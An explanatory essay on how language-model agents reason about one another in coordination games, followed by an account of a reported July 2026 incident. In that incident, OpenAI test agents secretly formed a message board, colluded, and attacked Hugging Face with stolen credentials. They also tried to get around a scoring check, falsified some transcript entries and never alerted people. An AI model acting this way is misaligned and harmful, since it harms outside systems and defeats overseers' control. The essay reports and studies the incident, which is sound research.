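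When models make mistakes, they tend to follow too few levels of belief. You et al. examined two open models and found that 75% of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers at fourth order, and 50% of Qwen3-32B's, were correct answers to a shorter question. For instance, a model asked about all four people might report only what Amy thinks Ben thinks. An agent that made this mistake in the email game would act as if it could follow fewer levels of belief than it needed to, and according to the table above, it would probably coordinate.

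These questions have definite answers, while the email game also requires probabilities. A player has to recognize that her partner may have received nothing and work out that the chance of this is slightly more than half. You et al. leave uncertain beliefs to later work.

### Choosing against a reasoning opponent

A model might answer such questions correctly but not use the answers when it has to choose, or it might play well without being able to answer them. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discuss this as the literal–functional gap.

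Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested choices directly in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In their first game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by shirking when the employer does not inspect. A computer program played the employer for 150 rounds. It tracked how often the employee worked and used its own past choices to estimate what the employee expected. Some models received an extra instruction to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

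| Employee | Points per round, plain prompt | Points per round, predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 | About chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 | Worse than chance |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | Not tested | |
| People | 0.55 | Not tested | |

Sohail and colleagues credit the extra instruction with improving the models' reasoning about the employer. This explanation is plausible for GPT-4.1, but the other two models scored more points without predicting any better than a coin toss. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds, so the employer could easily anticipate it. With the instruction, it worked in about 40%. Its score may have risen mainly because it stopped making the same choice nearly every time.

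The second game was 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three programs, with depths 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and its score rose as its opponents became deeper, while people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell steeply. Sohail and colleagues estimated each player's depth by fitting a mathematical model to its choices. GPT-5 mostly played one level above its opponent, which meant depth 3 against the depth-2 program. People and DeepSeek did this reliably only against the depth-0 program, though both partly adjusted to the depth-1 program.

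The comparison again favours the models. They saw a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds and no record. The estimates also leave out the 45% of rounds in which no single depth stood out. A player can also beat a program by spotting a pattern in its choices, without working out what the program predicts. Still, GPT-5 adapted its play to the opponent. It dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

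### Models that keep to one depth

Other models seem to reason to the same depth in every round. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studied six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models.

One of his two games is the beauty contest, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If a naive player guesses 50, a depth-1 player guesses 33 and a depth-2 player guesses 22. If rationality is common knowledge, everyone guesses zero. People guess about 37 on average, and their guesses spread over several depths. Each Qwen model guessed only one or two numbers. These numbers mostly fell as model size increased, up to 14 billion parameters, which suggests that the larger models reasoned at greater depth.

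The largest model broke the pattern by guessing 44.44 at every setting. That is less than one step of reasoning from 50, but it is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from a different starting point. We can infer a player's depth from a guess only if we know where the player began, and the depth-0 rule in the email game raises the same difficulty.

In the other game, four players each receive 20 tokens in every round and decide how many to contribute to a shared fund. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains from contributions, but each player does better by keeping her tokens. People start by contributing about half, and in the data Teo used, their contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Contributions from models of every size stayed level or rose.

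If players know which round is the last, they have no reason to contribute in it. They then have no reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first. The argument in the email game works in much the same way, starting from a player who is certain to wait. Teo's models did not take even the first step of this reasoning. When the prompt marked the last round, the largest instruction-tuned model kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five settings he tried. However, it contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. Teo concludes that the models recall a response that suits the type of game rather than working one out from the current round.

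### Games with unreliable messages

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play a repeated stag hunt, a standard coordination game. In the main version, five copies of one model each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A stag hunter gets 4 if at least three players hunt the stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter always gets 2. The players announce their choices one after another in a record that everyone can read.

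Software secretly reversed some players' choices. It changed both the announced choice and the one that counted, and had the model write a new justification to match. The hunt succeeded 97% of the time with one player reversed and 12% of the time with four.

Most of this apparent collapse of coordination comes directly from the software reversing players' choices. If all five players choose the stag and the software reverses four of them, only one stag hunter remains. Going by the players' original choices, the hunt would have succeeded 78% of the time. The false reports had some effect on those choices, since players were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag when all the earlier reports were "stag" than when none were.

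A simple rule describes most of this behaviour. A player takes the share of "stag" reports so far as the chance that each other player will hunt the stag, and hunts the stag if that chance is high enough. This rule matched 83% of the choices by players whose reports the software left alone, and a version that also weighed each speaker's record matched 85%. Neither version involves beliefs about other players' beliefs, but the match does not prove that the models reason this way.

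Coordination was also easy in the main version of the game. If each of the other four players chooses by coin toss, hunting the stag earns 2.75 on average and hunting the hare earns 2, although Liu and colleagues call hunting hares the risk-dominant outcome. Hunting the stag is better as long as each of the others hunts it with probability above about 0.39. The prompt also told the players to help the group reach the best equilibrium. So it is no surprise that moderate doubts did little damage, and the result is little evidence about games in which a player loses more by acting alone than it gains by coordinating.

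No messages were lost in this experiment, and nobody had to confirm receiving one. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) examines how well language models withstand hostile players when exchanging non-binding messages in coordination games. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) covers lost, delayed and corrupted messages, but treats them as a reliability problem. It points out that a message that arrives in readable form can still be outdated or false. In the email game, by contrast, the messages are always true, and players are unsure only about who has received them.

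### Attempts to test common knowledge

A word game in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) isolates the effect of what one player knows about the other's knowledge. A tailor and a surgeon win if they pick the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". In one version, each knows the other's job and both know this, so "stitches" is the natural choice because it fits both jobs. In the other version, the surgeon doesn't know who his partner is, and the tailor knows that he doesn't. He knows only his own job, so the tailor should expect him to pick "scalpel" and choose it too. The tailor knows both jobs in both versions, but her best word changes with what the surgeon knows. The game is closer to the email game than the stag hunt is, but it requires only a few levels of belief and involves no messages.

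Tianqi Song and three co-authors propose an experiment on common knowledge in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Several language models would explore a grid, work out the colour of a key, and unlock a door at the same moment. Some groups would chat freely, some would have to state their own beliefs, and some would also have to state what they think the others believe. Song and co-authors would count the group as having approximate common knowledge once three conditions hold:

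- The agents' beliefs about the key, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, agree.
- The agents have told each other that they know this.
- No agent changes its mind for three turns.

The paper has no results yet. Song and co-authors expect the third kind of prompt to work best, with agreement of at least 90%.

Their standard is weaker than the one coordination may require. After only two messages arrive in the email game, each player knows that the state is good and that the other knows it. Yet both still wait if the loss from acting alone exceeds the gain from coordinating. The agents in the proposed experiment would also write everything in a transcript that all of them can read. If they all know this, anything written there becomes common knowledge at once, without any statements about beliefs. The experiment would therefore test whether models use a public record, and its designers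 leave unreliable communication to later work.

### What each agent expects of the other

The evidence so far allows two opposite predictions. Agents that stop reasoning after two or three levels would act together in about 87% of email games, although the theory predicts that they never will, so unreliable messages could not be relied on to keep them from colluding. But an agent that knows the textbook argument might refuse to act however many confirmations it received, even when someone needed it to coordinate.

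The two kinds of agent do badly together. If a player of depth 2 is paired with a partner that always waits, the depth-2 player acts alone nearly every time the state is good and loses an average of about 1.75 per game.

However, knowing the argument is not enough reason to refuse to act, because the argument assumes that both players follow it and expect each other to. Suppose an agent has received many messages and thinks its partner is either a shallow reasoner, who would act by now, or someone who always waits. The agent should act if it is more than two-thirds confident that its partner is the shallow reasoner, and otherwise wait. A very capable agent could therefore coordinate easily with a simple partner but fail to coordinate with a copy of itself.

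There is some evidence that stronger models move towards the textbook answer. Teo reports that the 25 models in Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) switched to defection in the last round of games with a known end, while Teo's own smaller models did not. He also cites a beauty contest run by Alekseenko and co-authors, in which leading models guessed about 18, roughly half the human average. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 much more likely to take the safe option in the light-signalling game of the previous section.

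However, 18 is far from zero. It lies between depth 2 and depth 3, and is the best guess for a player who expects an average of 27. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 also stayed one level above its opponents. Both results fit a model that tries to stay slightly ahead of its partner better than one that reasons without limit. In the email game, such an agent would require at most one more message than a depth-2 partner does, which would lower the coordination rate by less than one percentage point.

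Coordination between two such agents could still break down over repeated games. If each began at depth 2 and moved up a level after every game, they would act together in only about 32% of games after a hundred rounds. It is unknown whether real models would do this, since the opponents in rock-paper-scissors had fixed depths.

It is also unclear how much a model's opinion of its partner affects its choice. GPT-5 adjusted to its opponents, but it had to infer from their play how deeply they reasoned. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), telling models that they faced a copy of themselves helped some of them in games that reward matching and hurt several in games where the players had to differ. But telling a model that its partner is a copy doesn't tell it how deeply that partner reasons, and none of these experiments gave models that information.

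An email-game experiment could show a model the same number of confirmations each time and vary only the description of its partner, from one that acts on any good news to one that always waits. The story would need to be disguised, since a model may recognise the generals and recite the known answer. Varying the loss from acting alone would help to detect this. When that loss is only 0.5, acting together is an equilibrium again, so a model that still answered that the messages could never be enough would be reciting the known answer.

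## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart coordinated on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

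OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study of the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### How the agents found one another

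The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a particular flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give access to the string. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own environment. But they all installed software from the same internal store, which did not hide one user's activity from another.

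One agent discovered that it could create folders in the store. Seven hours later, on the evening of July 8, it had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed other agents using the store, so it put a request for help in a folder's name. Other agents found the request and replied the same way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Agents had done something similar during training in May, when some left notes for each other in the store. An OpenAI team noticed the notes late that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI erased the old notes when it rebuilt the store in early July, but most of the agents on the new board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while those notes existed.

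### How they divided the work

About 37,000 of the posts shared information or ideas, and 19,000 asked questions or made requests. Fewer than 4,000 were explicitly about coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

Ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder shared all its notes with the new agent, which then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from this agent, either directly or through others.

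The agents also developed rules for shared resources. A resource could have an owner, and agents posted HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to let them proceed and VETO to object. On July 11, after one agent showed a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Several agents took charge and assigned the others to different parts of the attack.

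Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents achieved things as a group that no single agent of similar ability could have. But the effort gained them nothing in the test, because they were trying to get around a check on how they had obtained their answers, and OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### Whose messages they followed

Agents often followed instructions from others they knew only by a name on the board. When one agent posted a HOLD while it prepared to copy data from Hugging Face, others waited for its permission to continue. Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. A different agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the company's findings, uses this case to show that agents did not consistently distrust goals they got from each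 other.

A stranger's message could also restrain an agent. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Anyone could post under any name. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not who that agent was or whether it was trustworthy. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

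One agent saw that another was probably uploading malicious datasets, judged this to be wrong, and refused to take part in the attack. A second agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. One of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion is that any refusal would make the plan fail. This plan could survive many refusals, and the agent that refused did not expose the others.

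### Agents that ended their own runs

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, the agents tried to learn what happened when the test scored an answer, but an agent stopped running once it submitted one. Some agents therefore arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped. Others tried to crash parts of their own environments to see whether those parts would restart. At least one of these agents never returned, and the others warned everybody not to repeat its experiment.

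Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and also approached agents that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to volunteer but later tried to delay by two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer decided to go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it did.

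An agent needs only a little concern for others to make this choice. Suppose it would give up a 2% chance of passing to run an experiment that raises the chances of 300 other agents by ten percentage points each. If it values another agent's success a thousandth as much as its own, volunteering is worth 0.001 × 300 × 0.1 = 0.03, more than the 0.02 it gives up. If its own chance were 50%, it would have to value each of the others' success about a sixtieth as much as its own.

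The agent that first proposed the scoring experiments backed out of one before submitting its own answer. It estimated the risk to its task at more than 10% and thought the method it was testing would help in fewer than 5% of cases.

### How far the evidence goes

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, which left out the training runs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They could not question the internal model. OpenAI let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest.

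The roughly 285 transcripts available on the first visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, while the final set of about 1,300 covered just over 90% of the activity on the board. At least 96 of these, or about 7%, contain entries that the agents falsified. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they cannot rule out subtler falsifications.

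The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, did much of the analysis. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. As an analyst, it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

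The investigation's independence is also open to question. OpenAI set the dates, could remove any information that was not already public, and commented on drafts. It also provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. Wijk and colleagues note in the PDF version that Greenblatt was a METR contractor, so the two organisations did not provide separate checks.

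The team replies that it took no payment and stands by its substantive conclusions. It also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the team states otherwise. The additional transcripts support the team's claim that OpenAI cooperated, but they cannot show whether the team would have written a harsher report under other terms.

The choice of transcripts is also a problem for questions about coordination, because the final set includes only agents that used the board. The set contains no evidence of how agents with similar tasks behaved if they never found the board.

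### A board that everyone could read

If all the agents had read every post and known that the others had too, the posts would have been common knowledge, and the email-game argument would not have applied.

The board fell well short of this. Agents arrived at different times, and the main list of posts grew so long that some agents set up separate mailboxes. Some agents lost their recent memory when their environments reset, and one of them found messages on the board that it did not remember writing.

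Agents also treated silence as permission to act, whereas players in the email game wait when they hear nothing. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate with a copy announced a countdown, received no veto, and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a riskier plan.

How much silence reveals depends on whether anyone is likely to have read the post. Suppose there is a 20% chance that another agent would object. If that agent has a 90% chance of reading the post in time, silence lowers the probability that it would object to about 2%. If it has only a 5% chance of reading the post, the probability remains about 19%.

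The board clearly let agents share discoveries. Whether it also mattered that everyone could see the same posts is harder to tell, because there is no comparable set of private messages. Agents addressed about 25,000 messages to particular recipients or marked them as coming from particular senders, but others could read those too.

### The same weights and training

About 95% of the attackers ran on the internal research model. As the email game shows, identical agents can still fail to coordinate if they reason step by step from different positions. But agents that share a habit of joining any group they find can act together without that reasoning.

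There is good evidence that the agents had a habit of collaborating through improvised channels. OpenAI had trained the internal model to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents also improvised their own channels, and the training reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

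The agents also had the same ideas independently. The founder of the main board did not know that a separate one had appeared about five hours earlier. Two agents invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. Agents often understood very short messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined too, so agents did not need identical weights to join. But OpenAI trained both models, and neither report compares how readily each model's agents joined after finding the board. Such a comparison would help separate the effect of shared weights from the effect of similar training.

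OpenAI also found that agents given the instructions and software setup of its coding product were less than 1% as likely to attack outside systems in ExploitGym. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the agents. However, the test did not measure their willingness to cooperate.

### A shared aim

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so a general way to pass the test would have helped them all, and one agent's success took nothing from another. The agents therefore had little reason to betray each other, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma. But agents with a shared aim can still fail to coordinate. In the email game, both players want to act together in the good state, but they wait instead.

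Analysis agents examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
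| To reset the software they were meant to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. They estimate that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI, however, describes the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident. Information about the scorer could help every agent, but a solution to one task helps only agents with that task, so if most agents wanted their own solutions, they could have joined the same attack for separate reasons.

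The investigators noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Explicit trades were rare, and most agents shared what they found without asking for anything in return. Posting a discovery took little effort and did not make it less useful to the agent that made it, so this is weak evidence of what the agents would do if sharing left them worse off.

### Little to lose by acting alone

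The email-game argument applies only if an agent would lose more by acting alone than it would gain by acting with others. For an agent with an impossible task, the loss was probably small. Suppose joining means giving up one's own task, and the joint project gives each member a 20% chance of passing if enough others join and no chance otherwise. An agent with a 1% chance on its own should join if it is more than 5% confident that enough others will. An agent with a 15% chance would need to be more than 75% confident, and one with a 50% chance should never join. On these numbers, the loss exceeds the gain only for agents with more than a 10% chance on their own.

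The record fits this explanation. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Each of them was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. However, agents with impossible tasks also searched more widely, so they were more likely to find the board. Agents with solvable tasks may not have used it because they never saw it.

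The choices of agents already on the board are better evidence. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little left to lose, and the agent that proposed the scoring experiments withdrew when the risk to its own task seemed too high. But these are selected examples, and the agent with the very large budget eventually volunteered too.

An agent could also benefit from the attack without knowing that any other agent would join, because stolen credentials or a useful record could immediately help the agent that found them. In that case, joining was not a gamble on other agents, unlike acting in the email game.

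### Predicting what the others would do

An agent that reasons exactly should wait if it has more to lose than to gain and can't be confident enough that others will act. If the agents were reasoning this way about a risky choice, those that reasoned more should have joined less often. OpenAI instead found that agents that used more reasoning were more likely to take part in the board. But those agents also ran for longer and had more time to find the board, so this finding is a poor test of the argument.

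The agents thought about one another. One justified continuing the attack by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The volunteer that had tried to delay wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It was reasoning about what the coordinator believed about it, which takes two levels of belief. Both passages involve far fewer levels than the long chain in the email game.

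Nobody has searched the transcripts for longer chains of beliefs about beliefs. Wijk and colleagues used a model to look for twelve kinds of behaviour across the full set, but such beliefs were not among them. They also had too little time to read much of the analysis of joint projects and team structures. A new search could count how many confirmations agents waited for before risky joint actions, and check whether they waited for more when they had more to lose.

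### Common knowledge and opposed interests

The incident refutes the claim that AI agents need common knowledge to act together. Hundreds of them joined one attack although they could not be sure who had written or read which messages. Even the board's founder misunderstood how it had begun, apparently believing that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. The agents' main shared belief about the scorer was also false, so it could not have been common knowledge.

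Rubinstein's result is unaffected, because most of the agents on the board probably had too little to lose for it to apply.

The incident does not show that agents with opposed interests would coordinate in the same way. The agents came from one developer, had similar tasks and could all pass the test. They still clashed when they needed the same resources. One group complained that another was blocking its queue of commands and had ignored requests to pause. Another agent considered not sharing a method until it had used it, apparently because heavy use by the others might lead people to notice the flaw and fix it.

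Agents with opposed interests would also have more reason to mislead each other. The impersonation that led to signed messages was an accident, and the agent responsible admitted it on the board. A rival could impersonate an agent deliberately, and other agents could not tell from an unknown agent's signature which side the signer was on.
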